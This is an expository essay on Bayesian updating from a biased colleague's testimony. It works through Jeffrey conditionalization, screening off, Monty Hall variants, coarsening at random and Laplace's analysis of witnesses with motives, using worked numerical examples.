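# Bayesian updating on reports from colleagues whose beliefs affect what they report

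## Background: learning that a colleague said something

Bayesian epistemology is the study of how confident a person should be in a claim and how new evidence should change that confidence, assuming that degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability. Most of the evidence a scientist relies on comes from other people, such as a colleague who runs a trial and reports the result. That colleague's opinions can affect which trials she runs, how she interprets an ambiguous result and whether she reports it at all. A Bayesian therefore needs an account of how to revise a belief in response to a report from someone who already had a view on the question.

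Let H be the hypothesis that a treatment works, and suppose that a listener gives H a probability of 0.5. A trial comes out favourable with probability 0.7 if the treatment works and 0.3 if it does not. A colleague who already believes in the treatment runs one trial and reports a favourable result. Let E be the event that the result is favourable and R the event that she reports it. The listener knew about her belief before she spoke, so the 0.5 already accounts for any evidence her belief provides. The listener now has to decide how far R should move that probability.

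### Credence and conditionalization

Bayesians call a degree of belief a credence and write it as a number between 0 and 1. A conditional credence, P(H|E), is the credence someone has in H on the supposition that E is true, and the usual formula for it is

P(H|E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided P(E) is not zero.

Conditionalization is the rule that when a person learns E, her new credence in H should equal her old P(H|E). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes this as first setting the credence in every possibility incompatible with E to zero, then scaling up the remaining credences by a common factor until they sum to 1.

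In the example there are four possibilities. The treatment works and the trial is favourable (0.35); it works and the trial is unfavourable (0.15); it does not work and the trial is favourable (0.15); it does not work and the trial is unfavourable (0.35). Someone who sees that the trial is favourable rules out the two unfavourable cases. She then doubles the remaining probabilities, 0.35 and 0.15, so that they sum to 1, which gives 0.7 and 0.3. Her credence in H rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

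The same calculation is quicker in odds. Bayes' rule in odds form is

P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)],

or new odds equal old odds times the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if H is true than if it is false. Here the old odds are 1:1 and the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.3, so the new odds are 7:3. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (2012), in *Preface*, explains a 70% probability of rain in just these terms, as a readiness to bet on rain at 7:3. A second favourable trial, independent of the first, would multiply the odds by 7/3 again and bring them to 49:9, a credence of about 0.84.

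E must include all the evidence the person has just received, a condition that textbooks state but users forget. Forgetting it does little harm when the person is in the clinic, but the listener only heard from a colleague, so E must include the fact that the colleague said it.

### A report and its content

In a case like this, one might learn that the trial was favourable, that the colleague says it was, or what the colleague believes about the treatment. Each bears on H in a different way.

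Learning E raises the listener's credence in H to 0.7, as above. Learning R could move it almost anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the colleague. If the colleague announces a favourable result exactly when she gets one, R is as informative as E and the credence rises to 0.7. If she would announce a favourable result whatever happened, it stays at 0.5, and if she reports the opposite of what she finds, it drops to 0.3. Learning what the colleague believes bears on H directly if her belief rests on evidence the listener has never seen. It also bears on how to interpret R, because a believer may report differently from a sceptic.

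The listener learns R, the proposition that the colleague said E. It is easy to go from "she told me that E" to "I have learned E" and condition on E instead of R, because conditioning on either one often gives the same answer.

Keith Hutchison (1999), in *What Are Conditional Probabilities Conditional Upon?*, argues for distinguishing a fact from the event of learning it, using an urn of eight coins. Two have heads on both sides, two have tails on both sides, and four are ordinary. Eve draws one at random, takes it behind a screen, and comes back showing one face to Adam. Adam sees a head. He is now certain that the coin has at least one head, which had a prior probability of 3/4. The prior probability of two heads was 1/4, so conditioning on "at least one head" raises it to 1/3.

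Whether 1/3 is right depends on what Eve was doing behind the screen. Suppose that she is honest throughout and that Adam knows her procedure in advance:

| How Eve decides what to show | Probability of two heads once Adam sees a head |
|---|---|
| A head only if there is no tail to show | 100% |
| Whichever face lands up in a fair toss | 50% |
| A head whenever there is one | 33.3% |
| Nothing half the time; otherwise a head on every ordinary coin and on half the two-headed ones | 20% |
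| A head only if the coin also has a tail | 0% |

Adam learns the same fact about the coin in every row. In the fair-toss row, a two-headed coin always shows heads and an ordinary coin shows heads half the time. There are twice as many ordinary coins, so each kind accounts for half of the heads he sees.

Hutchison's remedy is to condition on having received the information. If Y is the fact and Y* is the event of finding it out, the new credence in X should be P(X and Y*) / P(Y*). In the 20% case, someone who ignores the difference between Y and Y* and trusts the figure of 1/3 will willingly pay $1 a time for a bet that returns $4 on two heads. He will get back about $4 for every $5 staked, even though nobody has told him anything false.

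One of Hutchison's examples is closer to ordinary testimony. During a flu epidemic, he is 20% confident that both secretaries are away. At work he finds a note saying that one of them is away. "At least one secretary is away" follows from "both are away", so conditioning on the content of the note would raise his confidence that both are. But the most likely author of the note is the other secretary, so Hutchison's confidence rightly falls.

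Face-value updating, which means conditioning on E itself once someone has reported it, sometimes works. Hutchison shows that it is sufficient for the source to always reveal E when E is true and never indicate E when it is false. He also gives a weaker sufficient condition, under which the source may leave some favourable results unreported, as long as it never invents any and the truth of H doesn't affect which ones it reports. If a colleague randomly forgets to mention half her favourable trials, the listener should still update to 0.7 when she does mention one.

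A defender of the standard rule can answer that none of this is a counterexample, because the rule already requires E to be the total evidence, and Adam's total evidence includes how he got it. Hutchison replies that in his set-up Adam understood the procedure before the draw, so it is not part of what he newly learns, and that respectable authors do in practice condition on the content. Glenn Shafer (2021), in *Comment*, grants that Bayesians mean to condition on everything they learn, including the fact that they learned it, but thinks they concede more than they notice by saying so. Conditioning in this way requires a protocol, which specifies what one might learn at each point and with what probability. Three yes-or-no observations made in a fixed order already generate 256 events, and only a small minority of those are things an observer could have just learned at some stage. Shafer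 thinks people often cannot provide such a model of their whole learning process.

Both sides would have the listener condition on R, so their dispute over how to word the rule matters little for a colleague's report. In *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty*, Bovens and Ferreira (2010) put the shared position well when they say that someone who receives a piece of information should update on having learned it as one of the many things she might have learned. The answer to the Monty Hall problem, the game-show puzzle in their title, depends on this point. Shafer's worry is harder to set aside, because the listener needs a view about what else the colleague might have said.

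An observer can learn as much from a predictable liar as from an honest witness, provided he knows when the liar will say what. Hutchison imagines Eve saying that 2 plus 2 is 5 if and only if the coin has two heads. An observer who knows this habit learns from her remark that the coin has two heads.

### Jeffrey's formula for uncertain evidence

A report often makes the listener more confident of E without making her certain. She then cannot use ordinary conditionalization on E, because it would raise her credence in E to 1. Richard Jeffrey proposed a more flexible rule for such cases, now known as Jeffrey conditionalization. In his example, a gambler glances at a dark sky, becomes more confident that the racecourse will be muddy, and so becomes more confident that a horse that runs well on mud will win.

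O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, apply the rule to testimony. Ian tells Jill that he observed E, and Jill does not fully trust his data gathering. Writing P′ for her credences after the report, the formula is

P′(H) = P(H|E) × P′(E) + P(H|not-E) × P′(not-E).

This is an average of the credence Jill would have in H if she were sure of E and the credence she would have if she were sure E was false, weighted by how likely she now thinks E and its negation are. In the running example these credences are 0.7 and 0.3. If the report leaves her 80% confident that the trial was favourable, her new credence in H is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. At P′(E) = 1 the formula gives 0.7, and at P′(E) = 0.5, which was her credence in E before anyone spoke, her credence in H stays at 0.5.

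The formula takes P′(E) as an input, so it doesn't explain why the report should have left her at 80% rather than 60% or 95%.

The 80% could arise as follows. The listener thinks there is a 0.25 probability that her colleague is a partisan, who would announce a favourable result whatever the trial found, and a 0.75 probability that the colleague reports exactly what the trial found. Whether the colleague is a partisan has no bearing on how the treatment performs. R therefore had probability 1 if the trial was favourable and 0.25 if it was not. Those two outcomes were equally likely beforehand, so P(E|R) = 1/1.25 = 0.8.

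Suppose the listener later discovers that the colleague is a partisan. Her credence in E should fall back to 0.5, and her credence in H should fall with it. Jeffrey conditionalization on E alone cannot produce this drop, because it preserves all credences conditional on E and on not-E. If partisanship and E were independent before the report, they remain independent after it, and the discovery would leave her credence in E at 0.8. Jonathan Weisberg raised the general problem with the example of a jelly bean that looks red under lighting that turns out to be tricky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this example alongside Jeffrey's rule. Conditioning on R avoids the problem because R connects the result with the character of the person reporting it.

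Jeffrey designed his rule partly for experiences too vague to put into words. Hutchison points out that even then one can condition on the proposition that the vague experience occurred, and he suspects, without arguing it at length, that Jeffrey's rule is redundant. Whether or not he is right about vague experiences such as a glance at the sky, a listener can say exactly what she heard a colleague say. Jeffrey's formula is still a convenient way to get from E to H, but the value of P′(E) should come from what she thinks about R.

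### Peers, and three questions

The colleague in the example is a peer, a word that philosophers use in several senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) distinguishes a likelihood peer, who is as likely as you to judge a given question correctly, from a conditional peer, who would be as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagreed. Someone can be a likelihood peer without being a conditional peer. For example, a person very confident that global warming is happening may think an acquaintance equally likely to judge the matter correctly, yet be over 95% confident that the acquaintance would be wrong if she denied it. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly considers people whose track records suggest that they are about equally reliable in a domain.

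Here a peer is a colleague whose competence is comparable to the listener's. She has similar training and ability and knows how to run a trial, but she need not be right as often as the listener about this treatment, and her reports of trials need not be as accurate as the listener's own observations would be. Some philosophers use a stricter definition, on which peers must match in every factor that affects their judgement, including relevant biases. Under that definition, peers could not differ in those biases, yet a listener may be worried about just such a difference.

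A competent colleague with a known opinion reports a favourable trial, and the listener wants to update on R. The listener first has to work out which conditional probabilities the update needs and whether any of them can safely be left out.

A listener still has to get those numbers from somewhere. Hutchison considers a case in which Adam does not know how Eve chooses what to reveal. Adam can guess and calculate a new credence from his guess, but the result is no more reliable than the guess. Listeners are usually in Adam's position, with some experience of the colleague but no written statement of her habits.

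Finally, people may use simple rules that implicitly set the probabilities they need. In O'Connor and Weatherall's rule, Jill trusts Ian's evidence less the further his credence in H is from hers. In a footnote, they consider instead giving Jill probabilities that Ian would share E if it occurred and if it did not, and having her apply Bayes' rule. They decide against this because it would require a great many modelling choices, most of them arbitrary. They add that one can always work backward from their rule to a relation between those probabilities, and so interpret the rule as the result of an unstated full Bayesian calculation. Whether that interpretation is reasonable depends on what the probabilities would have to be.

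## The probabilities the update needs

A listener who hears R needs three numbers to update her credence in E: her prior credence in E, and the probabilities that the colleague would report E if it were true and if it were false. To then update her credence in H, she also needs an assumption about the colleague, which is easy to miss because Jeffrey's formula has no term for it.

### From the report to the result

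The colleague can report a favourable result after a favourable trial or after an unfavourable one. P(R) is the sum of the probabilities of these two cases, and P(E|R) is the first case's share of that sum:

P(E|R) = P(R|E) × P(E) / [P(R|E) × P(E) + P(R|not-E) × P(not-E)].

Suppose the colleague reports a favourable result with probability 0.9 when the trial is favourable and 0.3 when it is not. If the listener starts with credence P(E) = 0.5 that the trial is favourable, a favourable report raises it to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75.

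In odds form the same calculation is

P(E|R) / P(not-E|R) = [P(E) / P(not-E)] × [P(R|E) / P(R|not-E)].

The last factor is the likelihood ratio of the report, here 0.9/0.3 = 3. The two reporting probabilities affect the update only through this ratio. A quieter colleague who reports a favourable result with probability 0.09 when there is one and 0.03 when there isn't also has a ratio of 3, so her report also raises the listener's probability to 0.75. The listener therefore needs to know only how many times more likely a colleague is to make the report when it is true than when it is false, not how often she speaks up.

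The two colleagues do differ in how much the absence of a favourable report lowers the credence in E. The talkative colleague gives no favourable report with probability 0.1 after a favourable trial and 0.7 after an unfavourable one, so the absence of one from her lowers the credence to 0.125. The absence of one from the taciturn colleague lowers it only to about 0.48.

The update needs the prior as well as the ratio. If the listener had thought a favourable trial unlikely, with P(E) = 0.1, a report with a ratio of 3 would raise her probability only to 0.25.

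Forensic scientists face the same problem when a laboratory reports that two DNA profiles match. Taroni, Garbolino and Bozza (2024), in *A probabilistic graphical model for assessing equivocal evidence*, distinguish the event E from the reported testimony R and calculate P(R) from the same two conditional probabilities. They also quote David Schum, who studied evidence and testimony, on how his approach differs from Jeffrey's. In Jeffrey's approach, the witness is unsure what he saw and gives his own probability for E, whereas in Schum's he testifies without qualification and the listener judges how credible he is. Schum's approach fits a colleague who simply announces a favourable trial.

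### From the result to the hypothesis

By the laws of probability,

P(H|R) = P(H|E and R) × P(E|R) + P(H|not-E and R) × P(not-E|R).

This is the general formula, and it holds for any colleague, honest or not. It differs from Jeffrey's formula only in that the credences in H it averages are conditional on R as well as on E or not-E. If R makes no difference to them, so that P(H|E and R) = P(H|E) and P(H|not-E and R) = P(H|not-E), the general formula becomes Jeffrey's, with P(E|R) as the new credence in E. In that case E screens off R from H, which means that once the listener knows how the trial came out, she learns nothing more about the treatment from the colleague's report that it was favourable. If E doesn't screen off R from H, Jeffrey's formula gives the right credence in H only when the errors in its two terms happen to cancel.

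With screening off, the example gives P(H|R) = 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6. Other likelihood ratios give:

| Likelihood ratio of the report | Credence in E | Credence in H |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 39 | 0.975 | 0.69 |
| Infinite (no false reports) | 1 | 0.70 |

A report that triples the odds of E multiplies the odds of H by only 1.5. The report is an imperfect guide to the trial, and the trial is an imperfect guide to the treatment, so the evidence weakens at each step. Lawyers call this structure cascaded inference. *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* gives the example of a witness who is not fully credible and who testifies that the defendant was at the scene of the crime. The court has to judge first whether the defendant was there, and then how strongly being there bears on guilt.

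The colleague has four reporting probabilities, one for each combination of H or not-H with E or not-E. If screening off holds, these reduce to two, because the truth of H makes no difference to what she says once the result is fixed. Taroni and colleagues draw this as a chain, H → E → R, with no arrow directly from H to R.

A biased colleague can satisfy this condition. Her belief in the treatment may be the only reason she reports 30% of unfavourable trials as favourable. But the listener already knew what she believed, and her belief is the same whether or not the treatment works, so H still affects R only through the trial's result. Bias of this kind changes the likelihood ratio, but Jeffrey's formula still holds.

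Jeffrey justified his formula by arguing that an experience that changes one's credence in E often leaves the credences conditional on E and on not-E unchanged, a property philosophers call rigidity. For a report, rigidity follows from screening off, so whether the listener may assume rigidity depends on how the colleague decides what to say.

### How screening off fails

It can fail if E describes the result too coarsely. Suppose favourable trials are either striking or marginal. A striking result has probability 0.4 if the treatment works and 0.1 if it doesn't. A marginal result has probability 0.3 if the treatment works and 0.2 if it doesn't, so the total probabilities of a favourable result are still 0.7 and 0.3. The colleague never reports an unfavourable trial as favourable. She reports every striking result and half of the marginal ones, but says only that the trial was favourable.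 The probability of R is then 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55 if the treatment works and 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 if it doesn't, so P(H|R) = 0.55/0.75, or about 0.73. Her report is better evidence for H than the fact that the trial was favourable, because it suggests that the result was striking.

Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues from cases like this that conditioning on E is too rigid. In his example, Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a coin, and someone who has bet on three heads learns that at least one of Al's and Betty's coins landed heads. If she learns it from a sign that says only that the two coins did not both land tails, her credence in three heads should be 1/6. If she learns it by seeing one of those two coins land heads, without knowing whose it is, her credence should be 1/4, since the other two coins are still as likely to be heads as tails. Yablo develops a rule on which how a person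 learns E can change the probabilities of the different ways E might be true. He grants that an orthodox Bayesian can instead add the circumstances of learning to the evidence, but he doubts that people can always handle a description of those circumstances consciously. The orthodox reply is more practical for a colleague's report, because the listener can divide the results more finely, into striking, marginal and unfavourable, and this finer division does screen off R from H.

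Describing the trial in more detail won't help if the colleague has other evidence about H. Suppose she also treats patients outside the trial, and since she last told the listener her opinion, she has seen how they are doing. She reports 90% of favourable trials as favourable, whether or not the treatment works. She sometimes decides that something went wrong in an unfavourable trial and reports it as favourable. She does this for 65% of unfavourable trials if the treatment works, because her other patients are mostly improving, and for 15% if it doesn't.

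Averaged over the listener's credences in H, the probability of a favourable report after an unfavourable trial is 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.3. The likelihood ratio for E is therefore still 3, and the credence in E rises to 0.75. But a false favourable report is now evidence for the treatment. If the listener knew that the trial was unfavourable and that the colleague had called it favourable, her credence in H would be 0.65 instead of 0.3. So P(H|R) = 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.65 × 0.25, or about 0.69, where Jeffrey's formula gives 0.6. This is close to the 0.7 she would have reached by seeing a favourable trial herself, even though the colleague misreports nearly a third of unfavourable trials.

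### When the listener can take a report at face value

Face-value updating sets the new credence in H to P(H|E), which is 0.7 in the example. If screening off holds and E bears on H, this is correct only when P(E|R) = 1, which requires that the colleague never falsely report a favourable result. The table shows that with P(E) = 0.5, a report needs a likelihood ratio of 39 to bring the listener within one percentage point of the face-value answer.

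A source that never says anything false can still mislead a listener who takes it at face value, as with Hutchison's urn. The Monty Hall problem is the best-known case. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and the other two hide goats. You choose door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and shows you a goat. Should you switch to door 2?

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Fallis and Lewis recommend asking how probable the evidence is on each hypothesis. In the standard Monty Hall problem, the host must open a door other than yours and reveal a goat, and he chooses at random if both other doors have goats. Suppose you pick door 1 and he opens door 3. He would do this with probability 1/2 if the car were behind door 1, and with probability 1 if it were behind door 2. The evidence is twice as probable if the car is behind door 2, so the probabilities become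 1/3 for door 1 and 2/3 for door 2, and you should switch.

Now suppose the host picks door 2 or door 3 at random, at the risk of revealing the car, and happens to open door 3 and reveal a goat. This outcome has probability 1/2 whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2. The car is therefore equally likely to be behind either door, and you gain nothing by switching.

| What the host does | Probability that he opens door 3 and shows a goat if the car is behind door 1 | The same if the car is behind door 2 | New probability of door 1 |
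|---|---|---|---|
| Must show a goat; tosses a coin if he has a choice | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Opens door 2 or door 3 at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Must show a goat; opens door 3 whenever he can | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Must show a goat; opens door 3 only if he has to | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In every row you learn that the car is not behind door 3. Someone who conditions on that fact alone crosses out door 3, rescales the remaining probabilities and gets 1/2 each time. Fallis and Lewis point out that even where this is the right answer, the reasoning is bad, because the person hasn't checked whether the evidence favours one of the remaining doors. They find similar faults in many published arguments for switching, which reach the correct answer to the standard puzzle by methods that fail on slight variations of it.

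### Coarsening at random

Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, explain such puzzles by distinguishing two spaces of possibilities. The naive space contains only the ways the world might be, which here are the three positions of the car. The sophisticated space pairs each of these with what the host does, so it includes his protocol. Conditioning in the sophisticated space gives the right answer. Face-value updating is conditioning in the naive space, and it gives the same answer if and only if the protocol meets a condition that statisticians call coarsening at random (CAR).

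Coarsening at random (CAR) applies to messages that are always true. It requires that, for each message, the sender be equally likely to give it in every possibility where it is true, ignoring possibilities with zero probability. The message is coarse because it narrows the truth down to a set of possibilities without showing which one is actual. It is random in the sense that its probability is the same whichever possibility in the set is actual.

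No host who must reveal a goat can satisfy CAR for both of the doors he might open. If he did, he would open door 3 with the same probability *a* whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2, and open door 2 with the same probability *b* whether it was behind door 1 or door 3. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3, so *a* = 1. If it is behind door 3, he has to open door 2, so *b* = 1. But if it is behind door 1, he opens exactly one of the two doors, so *a* + *b* = 1, which contradicts *a* = *b* = 1. A host who opens door 3 whenever possible satisfies CAR for door 3 but not for door 2, because he opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3.

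Grünwald and Halpern generalise this argument. Each message contributes an unknown, and each kind of possibility that the messages can distinguish contributes an equation. There are often more equations than unknowns, and then there may be no solution. Their main results are these:

- Every protocol satisfies CAR if the possible messages never overlap, meaning that no two of them could be true together. This is the only case in which CAR is guaranteed.
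- With two overlapping messages, both of which the sender sometimes uses, CAR can hold only if the probability that both are true is 0 or 1.
- With three messages in use, CAR can hold only in a few special arrangements. In one of these exactly two of the messages are true, and if any pair might be the true one, the sender has to choose between them with probability exactly 1/2.

CAR holds when the sender picks a question without regard to the answer, the possible answers to each question don't overlap, and the sender answers truthfully. The host who opens a door at random meets these conditions, because he in effect picks either "Is the car behind door 2?" or "Is it behind door 3?" at random and answers it. Some more complicated procedures also satisfy CAR, but they need finely tuned probabilities.

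The results are less discouraging than they look for an honest colleague who reports on one trial. If she always says whether it was favourable or unfavourable, her messages don't overlap, and the listener can take them at face value. Problems arise if she sometimes stays silent, because silence taken at face value means only that the trial came out one way or the other, which overlaps with both of the other messages. Suppose she reports every unfavourable trial but forgets to mention a random half of the favourable ones. The listener can still take "favourable" at face value, by Hutchison's weaker condition. But if she has run a trial and mentions no result, the trial must have been favourable, and the listener's credence in H should rise to 0.7.

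The listener cannot test CAR by counting reports. Grünwald and Halpern cite a proof by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that any pattern of frequencies among a finite set of messages is compatible with CAR. They illustrate the difficulty with a drug study in which some patients drop out before their final blood pressure reading. Researchers can estimate the drug's effect from the remaining patients if it affects the dropouts in the same way. Data from the remaining patients can't show whether it does, and in one actual study the physicians judged that the effect on dropouts was very different.

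The same difficulty arises with a colleague who sometimes reports falsely. Suppose the listener knows that half of her trials were favourable and that she announced a favourable result after 60% of all her trials. She might announce a favourable result with probability 0.9 after a favourable trial and 0.3 after an unfavourable one. The 60% figure would also fit probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6, which would make her reports worthless, or 0.3 and 0.9, which would make them evidence against what she says. To distinguish these cases, the listener has to check some reports against actual results or know something else about the colleague.

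Grünwald and Halpern extend CAR to Jeffrey conditionalization. Here the message gives a probability to each part of a division of the possibilities, such as 75% for E and 25% for not-E, and they assume that these probabilities are accurate given the message. Jeffrey's rule is then correct if and only if the message is equally probable in all the possibilities within each part. For a division into E and not-E, the probability of R must be constant within E and constant within not-E, whether or not H is true, which is the screening-off condition again.

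They describe this condition as more stringent than ordinary CAR, but they prove that when all the messages concern the same division, some probability distribution satisfies it for all of them at once. Reports on a single trial all concern the same division, into favourable and unfavourable, so Jeffrey's rule can be right whatever the colleague says. If messages give probabilities to overlapping claims, Jeffrey's rule generally doesn't apply. A common substitute is to adopt the new distribution closest to the old one, as measured by relative entropy. Grünwald and Halpern show that for two overlapping claims this substitute almost never agrees with conditioning in the sophisticated space.

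### When the protocol is unknown

A Bayesian who doesn't know the protocol can assign probabilities to the possible protocols. Suppose the listener thinks it equally likely that the colleague is careful, with reporting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, or careless, with 0.9 and 0.5. If the colleague's carefulness has no bearing on the trial or the treatment, the listener averages the probabilities to get 0.9 and 0.3, as in the original example. The listener must average the probabilities, not the likelihood ratios, because averaging the ratios of 9 and 1.8 gives 5.4, well above the correct ratio of 3. In Monty Hall, a contestant who has no idea which door the host prefers can assign an average probability of 1/2 to the host opening door 3 when he has the choice, which gives the familiar answer of 1/3 for door 1.

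As Hutchison pointed out, the answer is no better than the guess behind it. The listener may not even be able to list the protocols. Grünwald and Halpern discuss Judy Benjamin, a lost soldier in a puzzle by Bas van Fraassen. Headquarters radios her the odds that she is in one area rather than another if she is in enemy territory. She could hardly have listed beforehand everything headquarters might say. A more modest approach, which Grünwald and Halpern credit to Robins, Rotnitzky and Scharfstein, is to put a prior on a single number that measures how far the protocol departs from CAR.

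Someone who doesn't want to choose a prior can calculate a credence for each possible protocol. *Updating with incomplete observations* (De Cooman and Zaffalon 2003) applies this approach to Grünwald and Halpern's problem, using imprecise probabilities. If the host must show a goat, the probability of door 1 after he opens door 3 is between 0 and 1/2, depending on which door he prefers to open. That is enough to decide what to do, since switching never lowers the chance of winning. A listener who is sure only that a colleague's likelihood ratio is between 1 and 9, and that screening off holds, can conclude that her credence in H should be between 0.5 and 0.66. If she can't put any limits on the ratio, the range widens to 0.3 to 0.7, and she can't say whether her credence should rise or fall from 0.5.

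Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Probability Updating*, look for a single answer that is safe against every protocol. In their example, someone throws a fair die and truthfully tells you either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. You don't know how she chooses between the two messages when the result is 3 or 4. If she tells you {1, 2, 3, 4}, naive conditioning gives each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4, while their method gives 1/3 each to 1 and 2, and 1/6 each to 3 and 4.

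This answer comes from a game in which a quizmaster chooses the protocol to make your predictions as bad as possible, and you choose your predictions to limit the damage. One measure of how bad a prediction is, logarithmic loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability you gave to the true outcome. Under this loss, the quizmaster's best protocol makes each outcome equally probable given every message that contains it. The paper calls this property RCAR, for "reverse CAR", because CAR requires each message to be equally probable given every outcome it contains. In the die example, a 3 gets probability 1/6 after either message, so the quizmaster can't increase your loss by switching between them.

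Naive conditioning does worse here on average. It always gives the true number a probability of 1/4, so its loss is always 2, using base-2 logarithms. The robust prediction has a loss of about 1.58 when the die shows 1, 2, 5 or 6, and about 2.58 when it shows 3 or 4, which averages to about 1.92 under every protocol.

Van Ommen and colleagues acknowledge that few people who send messages are trying to be as uninformative as possible. They defend the method as a guarantee for someone who doesn't want to assume anything about the sender, and add that a Bayesian can read its answer as a recommendation to use a particular prior over protocols. For Monty Hall, that prior is the natural one, and the answer is again 1/3 for staying and 2/3 for switching.

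The guarantee requires you to know every message the sender might have given. The answer can also depend on how you measure loss. In one variant of Monty Hall, where the host opens either one door or two others together, logarithmic loss gives a particular door a probability of 1/3 after one of the messages, while squared-error loss gives it about 0.38. The paper proves that this dependence disappears, for a broad class of loss functions, if each message leaves only two possibilities or if the messages have a certain exchange property from matroid theory. Worst-case reasoning can also lead someone to make a plan before a message arrives and reject it afterwards. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2011) traces this inconsistency to the imagined opponent having different information in the two cases.

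For a colleague's report, the most serious limitation is that the sender is not allowed to lie. Van Ommen and colleagues leave to future work a version for messages that are evidence of the truth but do not guarantee it, which might serve as a worst-case counterpart to Jeffrey's rule. If the listener drops the ban on lying and assumes nothing about how the colleague reports, the worst case is a colleague whose reports have no connection with her results. The safe response is then to ignore her and leave the credence in H at 0.5, which would lose a lot of information if she is reliable.

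## How a colleague's beliefs enter her reports

A colleague who believes in the treatment might report that a trial was favourable when it wasn't, because she misread the records or made the result up. She might also report only true results but leave out the ones she didn't like. Each habit gives her a different reporting disposition, which is the probability that she would make each possible report, given what happened and what she believes. How much a listener should discount her report depends on which habit the listener suspects.

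### Misreading

Suppose the records of 30% of trials are too messy to show the result, and that messy records are equally common after favourable and unfavourable trials. The colleague reads clear records correctly, but she has to classify each messy one as favourable or unfavourable. Her credence in H is 0.9, so before she looks at any records she gives a favourable result a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. A messy record doesn't change that probability, so her honest best guess is that the trial was favourable.

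She therefore reports every favourable trial and 30% of the unfavourable ones as favourable. If the listener starts with P(E) = 0.5, she should respond to a favourable report by raising P(E) to 1/1.3, or about 0.77, and her credence in H to 0.61. An unfavourable report means that the records were clear, so the listener can be certain that E is false.

This colleague is sincere, and her guesses are reasonable given what she believes. But when a record is messy, her guess reflects only her opinion of the treatment, which the listener had already taken into account before the trial. A listener who took the guess at face value would count that opinion twice. The colleague could avoid this by answering "unclear" when the records are messy, and then her "favourable" would be conclusive.

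A sceptic whose credence in H is 0.1 would call the same messy records unfavourable, so the listener could trust her favourable reports completely but would have to discount her unfavourable ones.

### Inventing

In an honest-or-invented model, the colleague reports the truth with some probability and otherwise makes up a report from a stated distribution. A believer who is honest with probability 0.6 and otherwise always reports "favourable" gives a favourable report with probability 1 after a favourable trial and 0.4 after an unfavourable one. Her favourable report raises the listener's credence in E from 0.5 to 1/1.4, or about 0.71. Her unfavourable report lowers that credence to 0, because she never invents one.

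Nobody's report should be quite that decisive. Suppose that when she is honest she still writes down the wrong result 5% of the time:

| Report | Probability if E | Probability if not-E | New credence in E | New credence in H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, no errors | 1 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Unfavourable, no errors | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Favourable, 5% errors | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
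| Unfavourable, 5% errors | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.32 |

When trials can err, her unfavourable report is 19 times as probable if E is false as if it is true. She gives unfavourable reports only when she is honest, so her 0.6 probability of honesty is a factor in both 0.57 and 0.03 and cancels, leaving the ratio of 95% to 5%. A believer who was honest only one time in ten would rarely report an unfavourable trial, but the listener should trust such a report just as much. Her favourable reports would be nearly worthless, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1.

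The cancellation depends on her never inventing a result she dislikes. Suppose instead that she invents favourable and unfavourable results in the proportions she would expect to see, so that a believer with a credence of 0.9 makes 66% of her invented results favourable. If we ignore errors, a favourable report then raises the credence in E to 0.77, and an unfavourable one lowers it only to 0.16. The unfavourable report is still stronger evidence, but by much less. A believer who occasionally invented an unfavourable result to look balanced would weaken her unfavourable reports in the same way.

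In the early nineteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace analysed a reporter with a motive in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. He imagines someone drawing one number from an urn that holds a thousand. A witness who tells the truth nine times in ten announces that it was 79. If the witness has no reason to prefer one false number to another, then when he lies about a different number, he says 79 only one time in 999. A false announcement of 79 then has probability 1/10,000 and a true one 9/10,000, so the probability that the number was 79 is 9/10, the same as the rate at which the witness tells the truth in general.

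Now suppose that the witness has a large stake on 79 and names it in one of every nine lies. The probability of a false announcement of 79 rises to 111/10,000, and the probability that the number was 79 falls to 9/120, or 0.075. Laplace notes that the same stake makes the witness more likely to tell the truth when 79 does come up. Even if he were then certain to announce it, the probability that the number was 79 would rise only to 10/121, about 0.083.

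Laplace also gets a low figure without assuming any motive, by allowing the witness only one possible lie. The urn now holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the same witness announces that the ball was white. Whenever he lies about a black ball he has to say "white", so the probability that it was white is only 9/1008. Similarly, anyone who lies about an unfavourable trial will say "favourable", just as an honest colleague would about a favourable one. A detailed false report is less likely to arise by chance, but that doesn't protect against a colleague who knows which details would help her case.

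The 1820 edition of his technical treatise handles lies and mistakes together. Laplace, in *Théorie Analytique des Probabilités*, lets p be the probability that the witness isn't trying to deceive and r the probability that he isn't mistaken. If the urn holds n tickets, the announced ticket is the right one with probability

pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)/(n − 1).

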